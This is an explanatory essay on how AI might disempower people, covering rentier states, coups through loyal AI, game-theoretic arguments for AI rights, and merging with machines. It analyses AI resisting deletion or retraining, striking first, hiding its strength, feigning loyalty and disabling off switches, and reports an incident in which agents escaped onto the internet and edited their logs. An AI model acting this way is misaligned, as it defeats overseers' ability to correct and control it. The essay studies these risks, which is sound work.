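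Votes decided little in Imperial Germany. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) describes how every man over 25 could vote after 1870, but landlords controlled voting in the countryside and parliament could not appoint ministers. Full democracy came in 1919, after the army had collapsed and the old elite feared revolution. An elite with an army of machines might have less reason to fear one.

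### The comparison with oil states

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare AI with oil. They argue that powerful people and organisations look after ordinary people because ordinary people make them money, through taxes or profits, and can threaten their hold on power, through votes or revolt. A government funded by taxes has a financial reason to build schools, because educated citizens earn more and so pay more tax, but one funded by oil gets almost no extra revenue from a new school. Economists call an oil-funded country a rentier state, and they call the tendency of resource-rich countries to do badly the resource curse. The "intelligence curse" is the same loss of incentive to invest in people when the money comes from AI.

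The Democratic Republic of Congo has untapped minerals worth over $24 trillion, but in 2024 nearly three quarters of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day. *The Intelligence Curse* also suggests using the share of government revenue that comes from taxes on companies as a warning sign in rich countries. In 2022, that share was 11.5% in the average country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. By comparison, oil provides about 30% of government revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia.

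But oil money does not always lead to neglect. Oman and Equatorial Guinea were both very poor in the 1970s, and each then spent decades under one autocrat. From 1995 to 2014 both earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea, where the president's small circle kept most of the money. Drago and Laine cite the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog for this comparison, who think that rulers spend oil money on the public when they fear being overthrown.

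Norway did better still. Its oil fund holds over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 per citizen. Norway was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil, and this seems to matter. Research by Masi and Ricciuti, cited by Drago and Laine, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

Other researchers doubt that resource wealth generally harms democracy. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, suggest it may do so only in some places, or only since the oil price rises of the 1970s. The United States and Canada grew rich partly on natural resources and stayed democratic, and oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela. A LessWrong commenter on *The Intelligence Curse* objects that Norway and Congo differ in too many ways for a comparison to prove much about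 institutions.

This research gives established democracies some reason for hope, since they resemble Norway more than Equatorial Guinea. But Norway gets most of its revenue from sources other than oil, and it still needs nurses, teachers and soldiers. No oil state has been able to do without people entirely. Drago and Laine expect AI to be worse than oil because it could replace those workers too, and because it won't run out. Saudi Arabia has a reason to develop its people's skills before the oil is gone, but a government funded by AI would not. Drago and Laine also doubt that fear of revolt would protect people as it did in Oman, because AI would help rulers detect plots, and drones could defeat an uprising.

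### Why elites gave people the vote

Acemoglu and Robinson's work on the nineteenth century helps explain why the threat of revolt matters. They argue that European elites gave the vote to poorer men, who were likely to tax them, mainly to prevent revolution.

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the poor can organise a revolution only in some years. In those years the elite could offer them money, but it has no reason to keep paying once the danger has passed. If such years are rare, the poor will not believe that the payments will last, so the elite has to offer them the vote, which it cannot easily take back. If such years are common, the poor can expect regular payments, because the elite will soon face another threat. Acemoglu and Robinson think this explains why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, got a welfare state before democracy.

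Riots in Hyde Park in 1866 came shortly before a reform that expanded Britain's electorate from 1.4 million to 2.5 million. The new voters gained a lot from later governments. Taxes rose from about 8% of national output in 1867 to 19% in 1927, and the share of ten-year-olds in school rose from 40% in 1870 to 100% in 1900.

Elites had reason to concede the vote if it cost them less than repression. The invented figures below show how automation might change that calculation for an elite whose wealth is 100.

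| Cost to the elite | Human police and workers | Machine police and workers |
|---|---|---|
| Running the police | 10 | 3 |
| Output lost to strikes | 5 | 0 |
| Risk that the police change sides and the elite loses everything | 10% × 100 = 10 | 1% × 100 = 1 |
| **Total cost of repression** | **25** | **4** |
| **Cost of conceding the vote** | **20** | **20** |

With human police, the elite loses 20 by conceding and 25 by repressing, so it concedes. With machines, it loses only 4 by repressing. Much of the difference comes from the third row, because soldiers and police officers have relatives in the crowd and may refuse to shoot. But if the elite thought there was more than a 17% chance that the machines would turn against it, it would expect to lose less by conceding.

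The elite might also prefer a handout to either choice, since a payment costing 2 would be cheaper than repression if it kept people quiet. In *Democratization or Repression*, Acemoglu and Robinson argue that elites have often avoided small concessions because these look weak and encourage people to demand more. An elite with reliable machine police would have less reason to worry about that. Carvalho thinks elites would have no incentive to support a basic income once they didn't need workers, but even a small risk of trouble might make them pay one. People could then live comfortably, as many do in Oman, on payments that the elite could stop at any time.

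Most rich countries already have universal suffrage, so their elites would have to take the vote away or make it meaningless. Acemoglu and Robinson assume for simplicity that nobody can withdraw the vote once people have it, though they acknowledge that coups happen. France introduced universal male suffrage after the revolution of 1848, took the vote from 2.8 million men in 1850, and had a coup the following year. AI would make such a reversal easier to enforce, but somebody would still have to want and organise it.

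Fear of revolution does not explain every extension of the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson think British women won it mostly because social attitudes changed. The suffragettes bombed railway stations but did not pose a serious threat of revolution. Acemoglu and Robinson add that giving women the vote redistributed little money from rich to poor, so it cost the elite little. If AI made supporting people very cheap, decent values among elites might be enough to get everyone else a good income. Getting elites to give up control of the AI itself would be harder, because they would have much more to lose.

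### When a few people rule through obedient AI

A small group might use AI to seize power without waiting for institutions to decay. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI that is openly loyal to him. Someone at an AI company could build secret loyalties into systems that a government later buys. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking and designing weapons.

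Coups have always needed many people's cooperation. If a president orders the army to surround parliament, some officers may stay in barracks, and others will wait to see who is winning. An army of obedient machines would not stay behind or wait. The coup's success would depend on whether the machines' designers had told them to obey the president or the law.

For most people, this human tyranny would differ little from subjugation by AI. They would have no say in the regime's decisions, no way to remove it, and nothing it needed that they could withhold. The AI that monitored their phones and guarded their streets would behave the same way whether a person directed it or it acted on its own. A human dictator might be easier to move to pity and would eventually die, though he could order the machines to obey his chosen heir.

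The dictator might not stay in charge either. One reply in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* points out that someone who uses AI to seize power has to trust it with that power, because he can't easily use people to control it. If the AI had only been pretending to be loyal, human tyranny would quickly give way to subjugation by the AI.

Kulveit and colleagues think that even people at the top could gradually lose control. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that their paper gives little reason to expect this if AI does what its owners want. A few dozen people might control the leading governments and AI companies, and truthful AI assistants could warn them if they were heading for disaster, so it is unclear why they would compete so hard that they all lost power.

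Competition could push even the people in charge to hand decisions to AI. If one company's directors spend a day checking each decision and its rival lets an AI decide in a second, the slower company may go out of business. But a few dozen people can negotiate more easily than eight billion, and owners who let an AI run a company can still keep the right to spend its profits. There is therefore a stronger case that most people could lose power this way than that everyone could.

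### Could AI advisers protect people?

In *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)*, Greenblatt (2025) wants AI companies to let other firms adapt their models to serve particular users. People could then have AI representatives whose loyalty did not depend on the company that built the model. He thinks this would largely solve the problem if everyone had one early enough. *One Person, One Bot* (2025) proposes giving every citizen an AI delegate that could handle complex legislation, so that large countries could return to direct democracy.

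Good advice would help people who still had some power to use. A union's AI could warn it that its members would be replaceable in five years and advise them to demand shares in the company now. It could do much less for workers the company had already replaced, because they would have little to bargain with. The government and the companies would also have AI advisers, probably more and better ones.

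Governments may also fail to avoid a danger they know about. Even if every government's AI warned that automating the army would leave citizens powerless, each government might go ahead for fear of being the only one without a machine army. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a LessWrong discussion, one of the paper's authors argues that aligning AI is necessary but not sufficient, and that nobody knows what to do even if the technical work succeeds.

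### Would voters notice in time?

Jedlička argues that people would not quietly accept political irrelevance. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down, such as protests and new political movements. He expects major conflict, perhaps well before AI is powerful enough to justify people's fears, because people act on what they think is coming. He calls such an upheaval a "social singularity".

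He is probably right that a smooth decline is unlikely. But a conflict can end badly for the public, depending partly on when it happens. A general strike could bring down a government that still needed workers, but one that had already automated its power stations and police might ignore it.

*Liberalism Forever* (2026) puts more trust in free markets and in democracies that correct market failures. It compares today's pessimists with Karl Marx, who correctly saw pressures on wages and a concentration of wealth but wrongly predicted that capitalism would end in crisis. Wages are now far higher than in his time. But if Acemoglu and Robinson are right, Marx was wrong partly because elites gave workers the vote for fear of revolution. Carvalho likewise attributes the welfare state to the threat of socialist revolution. Marx's mistake is therefore less reassuring about a future in which elites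 don't fear revolution.

Voters may also notice the problem and blame one another for it. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models an elite that needs majority support for its policies but is unsure which policies it will want later. It gains by keeping the public almost evenly divided, because it then needs to persuade only a few people to get a new majority. As AI makes persuasion cheaper, the elite divides the public faster. Competition between two elites can have the opposite effect, since each may try to build a united majority that its rival would find hard to break up. This suggests that voters would be safer if no single group controlled the most persuasive AI, though the paper does not measure how persuasive AI is.

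### Can law hold without leverage?

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, expects people to keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. It relies on politics to prevent forms of disempowerment that redistributing money would not prevent. AI could also help people use their rights. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) suggests that AI could make legal help much cheaper, so a tenant who can't afford a lawyer today might be able to challenge her landlord. The same paper expects strong pressure to replace human decisions with AI decisions once AI gets people better results than they could get themselves.

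The law already protects many people who have little economic leverage. A severely disabled man who has never had a job can sue his government and win, and the government will usually pay. This is good evidence that rights do not depend on each person's usefulness. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if nobody were useful, because the judges and officials who enforce his rights are people the state needs. They also know that they or their children might one day be disabled.

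*The Intelligence Curse* concludes that good institutions are essential but would not be stable by themselves, and it recommends spreading technology that keeps people economically useful. That could delay the problem, but it would stop working if machines eventually did everything better and more cheaply than people.

Laws would be more likely to last if many people or organisations with different interests had to cooperate to break them. A legislature could, for example, split control of police machines between several bodies and have the machines refuse any order a court had forbidden. It would need to do this while it still had human police to enforce the law.

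## Partnership by law and exchange, and whether it can last

Laws might also bind AI systems directly, if AIs could own things, make contracts and answer in court for breaking them. For example, an AI that owns its servers might rent a building from a human landlord and agree to design a vaccine for a hospital in return for a year's use of the hospital's computers. If the hospital then refused to hand over the computers, the AI could sue and win, as could the neighbours if the AI's cooling system flooded their house. A council with equal numbers of human and AI members could decide how much of the region's electricity may go to computing, and neither half would be able to pass a rule without the other.

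The people and AIs in this example remain separate parties with different aims. They are partners only if both sides obey the court and the council when decisions go against them. Trade alone would not make them partners, since someone who buys water from a monopoly has no share in its decisions. People have obvious reasons to want such an arrangement, but a superintelligence would need a reason to accept it and keep accepting it.

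In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the legal scholar Salib and the philosopher Goldstein write about AI that plans ahead, has aims its owners do not share, and would have some chance of winning a fight with humanity but could also lose. They call such AI moderately powerful, and they think even some superintelligences might fit the description.

### Why each side might strike first

Under present law an AI is property, so its owner can delete it, retrain it or make it work around the clock. Salib and Goldstein argue that companies will want to replace even a partly misaligned AI, because one whose goals overlap with the company's by 40% is worth much less than one with an 80% overlap. An AI that expects this has a reason to resist, since it cannot achieve its goals once deleted. The police and the army would take the company's side, so the AI also has a reason to disable everyone who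 might help the company. Replacing the AI benefits the company but exposes everybody to the risk that it will fight back.

Salib and Goldstein model humans and an AI as players in a game in which each side either attacks the other or leaves it alone. An attack is anything that permanently stops the other side from pursuing its aims, so attacks by humans include deleting or retraining the AI.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
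|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | AI 3,000, humans 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by holding back. If humans hold back, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is therefore better for the AI whatever humans do, and the same reasoning applies to humans. In this prisoner's dilemma, both attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if both held back.

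The numbers are invented, and only their order matters for this result. Salib and Goldstein chose a prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest kind of game to escape, and real relations with AI might be easier. If a surprise attack destroyed so much that it was worth only 2,500, for example, each side would prefer to leave the other alone as long as it expected the same in return.

### Why promises and protections may not be enough

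Humans and the AI could sign an agreement not to attack each other, but nobody could enforce it. If the AI broke the agreement and won, no court would be left to sue it in. Threatening to punish the AI would not help either, because an AI that already expects to be deleted has nothing more to lose.

People could instead protect AIs roughly as they protect animals, by outlawing needless deletion while still making the AIs work for them. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, the AI gets a payoff of 1,500 by obeying and 1,000 by fighting, so it obeys. Humans get 3,500 from its work and would get 3,000 by leaving it alone, so they keep it at work. Oddly, kindness would endanger this peace, because if people stopped exploiting the AI and left it alone, it would gain by attacking them.

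The result also depends on the exact numbers. If a surprise attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans and the AI have only 3,999 to share when the AI works for humans. The AI needs more than 1,000 to obey, and humans need more than 3,000 to prefer its work to leaving it alone, so no division satisfies both. Every such protection also burdens people in some way, so an AI would expect them to drop it when it became inconvenient.

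### Trade as a reason to keep the peace

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs three rights that companies already have: to make contracts, own property, and sue those who harm them. An AI gains little from a contract if anyone can confiscate what it earns, or from property if anyone may destroy the AI itself.

With these rights, the AI in the opening example can design the vaccine first and trust a court to make the hospital pay. A court can enforce a deal of that size, though it could not enforce a promise to spare humanity. Each deal benefits both sides. In Salib and Goldstein's illustration, each side gains 3 units per deal, so after 1,667 deals it has earned 5,001, more than it could have gained by a surprise attack, and it can keep earning.

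This calculation treats a gain in the distant future as equal to one today. Salib and Goldstein write that giving later gains less weight would generally just mean that more deals were necessary, but it could also make trade worth less than a surprise attack, however many deals are possible. If each deal has a 0.1% chance of being the last, all future trade is worth only 3/0.001, or 3,000, on average. Trade beats a surprise attack only if that chance is below 0.06%. Billions of small deals a year might keep the chance per deal that low, but each might also be worth much less than 3.

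The two sides also must not know when trade will end. If everyone knew that the AI would stop needing people on 1 January 2050, people would expect an attack that day and would do better to attack the day before. The AI would expect this and attack a day earlier, and the same reasoning would apply to each earlier day, back to the present.

Even if lasting trade is worth more than war, a side that expects an attack does better by attacking. This makes the new game a "stag hunt", in which both peace and war are stable and each side's best choice depends on what it expects from the other. Say lasting trade is worth 6,000. A side that keeps trading gets 6,000 if the other side does too and nothing if the other side attacks, so it should trade only if it thinks the chance of an attack is below 50%. If trade is worth 50,000, that threshold rises to about 98%.

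Salib and Goldstein therefore want people to grant AIs rights early, while refusing would still be safe and profitable, because an AI would have more reason to trust a gesture that required a sacrifice. They would wait only until AIs can use the rights sensibly, much as the law lets children out of most contracts they sign. Today's AIs do not always show such judgment. One customer talked a shop's chatbot into an 80% discount on an £8,000 order.

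There is some evidence that trade makes peace between people more likely. Salib and Goldstein cite research that found less religious conflict in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had a history of trading. In an experiment, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But Britain and Germany went to war in 1914 despite trading with each other, and none of this research concerns a trading partner that can copy itself or far outthink the other.

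### What share people could bargain for

Trade gives both sides something to divide, and how much people get depends on what would happen without a deal. The mathematician John Nash proposed a standard way to work this out. Let the total be 1, and let *d*<sub>H</sub> and *d*<sub>A</sub> be what humans and the AI could each get without a deal. If humans receive *x*, their gain from the deal is *x* − *d*<sub>H</sub> and the AI's is 1 − *x* − *d*<sub>A</sub>. Nash's solution is the division that makes the product of these gains as large as possible, which gives

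*x* = (1 + *d*<sub>H</sub> − *d*<sub>A</sub>)/2.

In other words, each side gets what it could have had anyway, and they split the rest equally.

| | Humans without a deal | AI without a deal | Left to split | Humans with a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly matched | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| AI much stronger | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| Nothing to gain | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 |

When *d*<sub>H</sub> + *d*<sub>A</sub> reaches 1, a deal adds nothing, and people keep only what they could have held on to by themselves.

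If the alternative to a deal is war, each side's share of the deal depends on its chance of winning and on how much the war would destroy. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a war that destroys 20% of everything and that each side has an even chance of winning. Each side could expect 0.4 of the total from fighting, and a deal would save the other 0.2, which they would split evenly. If the AI instead had a 95% chance of winning, it could expect 0.76 from fighting and people 0.04, so people would get 0.14 in a deal. If the AI also found a way to win while destroying only 1%, people's share would fall to about 0.05.

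A weak side can therefore get better terms by making war more destructive. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency. They think this would hurt AIs much more than people, since most ordinary computing runs on other chips. If a war would then destroy half of everything the two sides wanted, people's share would rise to 0.275, even though the AI would still have a 95% chance of winning. But the system might go off by mistake, and an AI might doubt that people would use it.

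Nash's formula also assumes that the two sides bargain equally well, which favors people. A superintelligence would be better at persuasion and could probably wait longer. In models where the sides take turns making offers, the more patient side gets a larger share, and an AI with backup copies could survive a winter without food deliveries much more easily than a city could.

A small share of the output could still make people rich if the economy grew enough. But it would not give them a say in decisions, and for that they would need something like the electricity council.

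### The commitment problem

An AI that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms, because it will later be able to demand better ones. Salib and Goldstein call this the Thucydides Trap, after the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of Athens's growing power.

If an AI is growing stronger, people could end up in a war with it that both sides would rather avoid. Suppose there are two periods, each with a total of 1 to divide. A war today would destroy 20% of both totals, and the winner would keep the rest. People have a 75% chance of winning today, so they can expect 0.6 in each period from fighting, or 1.2 altogether. If they wait, the AI will be much stronger in the second period, and they will get only 0.15 then. Even if the AI gave them everything today, they would end up with 1.15, so they do better by fighting.

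Both sides would prefer a deal that gave people 0.65 in each period. People would get 1.3 in total, and the AI would get 0.7 instead of the 0.4 it could expect from war. But nobody could hold the AI to this deal once it was stronger. People therefore have a reason to attack now, and an AI that understands this has a reason to hide its strength or strike first.

Salib and Goldstein argue that trade avoids the trap because it makes both sides richer. Trade can do this if growth is fast enough. Suppose it raises the second period's total from 1 to 5. People's 15% is then worth 0.75. Adding the 0.7 they get today under Nash's formula brings their total to 1.45, more than the 1.2 they would get from war. This calculation counts only what people receive, so it might not persuade those who also care about who will be in charge. It also assumes that the stronger AI will still gain something from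 a deal.

Slowing the change in power would also help. Salib and Goldstein would make AIs' rights conditional on duties. An AI could not improve its own abilities without human oversight, or spend its money on weapons or political influence, and it would have to record how it used its computing power. Fines would depend on how much a violation had helped the AI become unbeatable, even if it had not yet hurt anyone. That is sensible, because once the AI had caused harm, it might be impossible to collect a fine. But inspectors would have to notice the violation first, and rival governments might excuse their own AIs for fear of falling behind.

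### Why people don't trade with ants

"We don't trade with ants" is a common reply to the idea that superintelligence would trade with humans. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, thinks people who say this underestimate how useful ants could be. Ants could clean the insides of pipes and the outsides of skyscrapers, or check whether a house's foundations were rotting. She estimates that a colony of a million ants eats about $3 worth of sugar a day and might work for $5. For that it could probably clean the floor of a small cafeteria, while a human cleaner costs around $35 an hour. People don't hire ants because they have no way to tell ants what to do or that the work would be paid. Ants may also lack the memory to keep a bargain for five minutes.

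Superintelligence could talk to people, so a huge difference in strength and intelligence need not rule out trade. It is less clear whether people would have anything to sell. Ants can do many things that humans can't, whereas Grace accepts that AI will probably be able to do everything people do eventually. She adds that AI might become very powerful before then, and that even a creature with no useful skills can offer to get out of the way. If people could tell ants to leave the kitchen or die, the ants could save their lives and people would avoid the effort of killing them.

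An arrangement like that would be a poor model for partnership. The ants leave because someone has threatened to kill them, and the same person could order them out of the garden next week. Even when they are paid for work, they might be paid badly. If the cleaning is worth $35 and the ants would do it for $5, Nash's formula gives them $20, but ants who could not organise or refuse would probably get $5.

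Memory could also be a problem for AIs, even though they can talk. A company might retrain an AI or replace it with a new version a month after the AI made a promise. Contracts with AIs would have to bind their successors, just as a company's contracts still bind it after its managers leave.

### What could hold it together when people are no longer useful

Salib and Goldstein accept that their scheme fails if people's work loses all its value to AIs, though comparative advantage might delay this. AIs might still trade with people for land or minerals, but only until they had bought what they wanted. If an AI could defeat humanity while losing almost nothing, Salib and Goldstein think giving it rights would make no difference. A partnership with such an AI would have to depend on something other than trade.

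Rival AIs might protect people for their own reasons. If two AIs each control 45% of the world's resources and people control the other 10%, neither AI can outweigh the other without people's help, so both have a reason to treat people well. But if three AIs each control 30%, any two can outweigh everyone else, and no AI needs people as allies, so having more AIs can leave people less protected. AIs might also agree to divide people's property among themselves. Salib and Goldstein point out that millions of copies of one AI with the same goals would act as a single party. Thompson mentions an argument by the economist Joshua Gans that even a lone AI might restrain itself, because it would have to build other AIs to gather resources and might not be able to control them. This would protect people only until the AI learned to control the AIs it built.

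AIs that did business with one another would also need stable law. If they seized people's land, each AI might worry that its own would be next, so they might prefer to respect everybody's. This is plausible, but a legal system can protect some owners while robbing others. Salib and Goldstein quote a historian's account of how the Inquisition in Portugal confiscated the wealth of merchants from families of converted Jews. Foreign merchants could not recover loans from imprisoned debtors, so they became reluctant to do business with Portuguese merchants in general. The Inquisition continued the seizures even though they hurt the whole country's trade. AIs could also tell humans apart from other AIs much more easily than the Inquisition could tell one Christian merchant from another.

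People could try to make the AI physically dependent on their consent. For example, chip factories might run only with codes that human officials had to renew every month. An off switch would help even if it were unreliable. In the case where people get 0.15, a switch with a 40% chance of stopping an attack would cut the AI's expected payoff from fighting from 0.75 to 0.45. That would double people's share to 0.3, even if they gained nothing extra when the switch worked. These measures fail if the AI can build its own factories, disable the switch or win over the officials. Winning over the officials might be easiest, since after twenty years of approving every request they may barely check new ones.

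Finally, AIs might keep the partnership going because they valued it. Salib and Goldstein speculate that AIs trained on human writing might prefer people to do certain tasks. It would help more if AIs wanted people to have a real say, because they would then have a reason to keep the courts fair and to help people stay capable of overruling AIs. But if only its own wishes keep an AI in the partnership, it can leave whenever they change, and people are in effect living under benevolent rule. They would be safer if several AIs shared this wish and could stop any that lost it, although people would still depend on the group.

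### Do rights for AI make people safer?

Salib and Goldstein expect AI rights to reduce the danger from AI, but Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues (2024), in *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions*, see such rights as a significant threat to human autonomy. They consider four futures, which differ in whether AI is conscious and whether society believes it is, and describe four ways people could lose power.

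| Route | What goes wrong | When it can happen |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | AIs pursue aims that conflict with people's, and people cannot control them | Whether or not AIs are conscious |
| Failed cooperation | People cannot meet AIs' needs without sacrificing their own, or the two cannot agree on how to run society | When AIs have rights |
| Exploited trust | AIs deceive people, or do dangerous things under cover of their legal protections | When AIs have rights |
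| Retaliation | AIs harm people in response to mistreatment | When AIs are conscious |

Fernandez and colleagues rate the risk of disempowerment as high if society believes that AIs are conscious, because it would then probably give them rights, and as medium if society doesn't believe this. They based these ratings on their own judgement, not measurement.

The two papers disagree largely because they start from different assumptions. Salib and Goldstein assume that a moderately powerful, misaligned AI without rights would almost certainly fight, so giving it rights cannot make a fight more likely. Fernandez and colleagues compare AIs that have rights with AIs that people use as tools and might lose control of. Rights add new dangers if companies can keep powerful AI under control, but the case for rights is much stronger if they can't.

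Even then, rights could make an eventual war worse. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that an AI might trade peacefully for years, use its earnings to become unbeatable, and then attack. People would lose that war, whereas they would have had some chance of winning an earlier one.

### Property, votes and privacy

AIs could also come to own nearly everything without attacking anyone. Suppose they start with 1% of all wealth, and their wealth grows by 20% a year while people's grows by 5%. They will own half of everything after about 34 years and 99% after about 69. By then people will be 29 times richer than when they started, but they will have little influence over what the economy produces. Taxing AIs' wealth could prevent this, if governments started before they depended on AIs for most of their revenue.

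Votes are harder to share with AIs than property is, because an AI can copy itself. In a town of 10,000 voters, an AI that made 10,001 copies of itself overnight could choose the mayor. Salib and Goldstein would not let AIs copy themselves freely, and they take no firm position on whether AIs should vote. They note that immigrants and foreign companies often have secure contracts even though they can't vote, partly because a government that taxed them too heavily would lose the benefits of dealing with them.

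AIs without votes might seek political influence in other ways, such as paying for campaigns. Giving AIs a fixed number of seats, like their half of the electricity council, would prevent them from gaining votes by copying themselves. But either half of such a council could block any decision, and if the AIs needed a decision less urgently than people did, they could hold out for better terms.

AIs might also have a strong moral claim on people's resources. Fernandez and colleagues discuss "super-beneficiaries", AIs that would get more wellbeing than humans from the same resources. A government that wanted to maximise total wellbeing might keep moving resources to these AIs until people had too little to live on. If the AIs were not conscious, people would have made this sacrifice for nothing.

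A right to privacy could let an AI hide preparations for an attack. If inspectors needed a warrant to examine an AI's memory, the AI might finish designing a weapon before they got one. Salib and Goldstein therefore oppose broad privacy rights for AIs. They add that wars often begin because the two sides disagree about which is stronger, so an AI that could conceal its abilities would make war more likely even if it had no plan to attack.

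### Suleyman's objection

Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, objects to much smaller steps than giving AIs property. In October 2026 Anthropic banned "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026), Suleyman called the attempt to protect AI models' welfare "very dangerous" and said Microsoft would not do the same while he was there.

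Suleyman (2026), in *A warning about ‘model welfare’*, had already criticised Claude's constitution, a document Anthropic uses in training. It tells Claude that Anthropic is not sure whether Claude is a being whose interests matter morally. Suleyman calls this circular because a model trained on such a document will express the same uncertainty, which people may then take as evidence that it has an inner life. This is a fair criticism of relying on what Claude says about itself. He also thinks that consciousness very likely requires a living body, which is much more disputed.

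Suleyman's warning about control is more important for partnership. He argues that it may be impossible to control an AI that believes it is conscious and has rights. He describes an incident in which about 1,200 AI agents, whose only task was to get a high score on a test, exchanged more than 70,000 messages, broke out onto the internet and edited their logs to hide it. He asks readers to imagine that the agents had also believed people were imprisoning them unfairly. But the agents escaped control in pursuit of a test score, without any grievance, so the incident doesn't show that a grievance would make AIs behave worse. Researchers could test that by training two copies of a model, with documents about its welfare in only one copy's training data, and comparing how often each copy resisted being shut down.

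Suleyman's doubts about consciousness do not affect Salib and Goldstein's proposal, because a company can own property and sue without being conscious. His worry about control is relevant, since an AI with property has something to defend. Salib and Goldstein would reply that any AI with goals of its own already has a reason to resist deletion, and that property at least gives it something to lose by fighting. Who is right depends mainly on whether companies can build very capable AI without goals of its own.

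### Taking rights back

Granting AIs rights might be hard to reverse if it turned out to be a mistake. Salib and Goldstein consider this the best argument against granting rights too early, though they expect that people would unite against AIs after a frightening event such as a failed takeover. But a slow loss of control might never produce such an event, and by the time people wanted to cancel AIs' rights, AIs might own the power stations and pay most of the taxes.

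Making the rights easy to cancel would weaken the reason for granting them, because an AI that might lose its rights after the next election would again have to consider striking first. As a compromise, a court could cancel the rights of an individual AI that had broken its duties, after a fair hearing, while other AIs kept theirs. Each AI would then have a reason to behave well and some assurance that people would not turn on it without cause. The court would still need a way to enforce its judgment against an AI that refused to accept it, and might have to rely on other AIs.

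## Partnership by merging people with machines

Some people hope to avoid having to enforce an agreement with AI by merging with it, joining human minds or bodies to machines so that the two are no longer separate parties. If that worked, nobody would have to stop the AI from breaking its promises to people, because people would be part of it.

### Vinge, Altman and Musk

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) gave an early version of the argument. Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030. He thought that competition would defeat any ban and that nobody could keep such a mind locked up. He compared it to a prisoner shut in a house by jailers who think a million times more slowly than he does. The prisoner would eventually offer them "helpful advice" that would also set him free.

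Vinge thought a superintelligent machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. Given the ways people treat animals, he thought extinction might not be the most frightening outcome. Superhuman minds might still want minds of roughly human ability as components. Some of these could be very like people, but so single-mindedly devoted to their task that a person like that today would be put in a mental hospital.

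He therefore recommended more work on amplifying human intelligence with computers. He expected this to be easier than building a mind from nothing, since humans already have the parts that are hardest to design. His suggestions included chess tournaments for teams of people and computers, and software that takes guidance from its user as well as giving advice. The best outcome he could hope for was that "humans themselves would become their own successors". He had also hoped to show that this route was clearly safer, but admitted that he could not. Because humans evolved to compete, often lethally, he thought a machine built from scratch might be kinder than an amplified human.

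Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was more hopeful in *The Merge* (2017). He argued that two species will come into conflict if both want to dominate the planet and only one can, so people should want to be on the same team as AI. He feared that humanity would otherwise be a "biological bootloader for digital intelligence", like the small program that starts a computer and is then no longer needed.

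Altman defines merging broadly, to include both electrodes in the brain and close friendship with a chatbot. He thought it had already begun, because phones direct what people do and social media affects how they feel. These are poor examples of partnership. Someone who can't stop looking at an app has no say in how it works, and friends are still separate parties who can fall out. Humans also fight one another despite being one species. Hudson (2017) pointed out in reply that Altman assumes the machines will want to bring people with them.

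Altman now has a commercial interest in the idea. OpenAI led an investment in his brain-interface company, Merge Labs, in January 2026, according to *The Merge is a Business Plan* (2026), a critical blog post. That is a reason not to treat his enthusiasm as independent evidence, though it doesn't make his argument wrong.

Elon Musk, who founded the brain-implant company Neuralink in 2016, puts more weight on the speed of communication. In an early talk reported by BioEdge, he feared that people would become house pets for robots and proposed a "neural lace", a mesh in the brain that would connect it to computers. By 2020 he was arguing that people without such a link would be like "house cats" even if things went well (Taipei Times, 2020). He says that people communicate at a few bits per second and AI can communicate at terabits per second, so for an AI, talking to a person would be "like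 talking to a tree" (Fortune, 2024).

In an October 2026 interview that the Chinese site Huxiu translated, Musk compared humans to chimpanzees in a nature reserve, with a superintelligence watching from a distance. He also said that keeping humans in ultimate control was not feasible as a matter of engineering. The same month, IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reported that he had begun to describe the bootloader outcome as a possible success if it spread superintelligence beyond Earth. In December he told *Tablet* magazine, in an interview also translated by Huxiu, that machine intelligence might become millions of times greater than all biological intelligence. He hoped it would act as humanity's guardian.

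A guardian that people cannot dismiss is a benevolent ruler. If Musk's ratio is right, his remedy has a problem, because a faster connection would join a person to something a million times larger without making the person's part any bigger.

### What *Genesis* recommends

Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and the technologists Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie discuss merging in a section of *Genesis* (2024) called *Coevolution*. Species coevolve when they change in response to each other, as hummingbirds' beaks and the flowers they feed from have both grown longer. *Genesis* asks whether people should likewise change themselves to suit AI, or make AI more like people.

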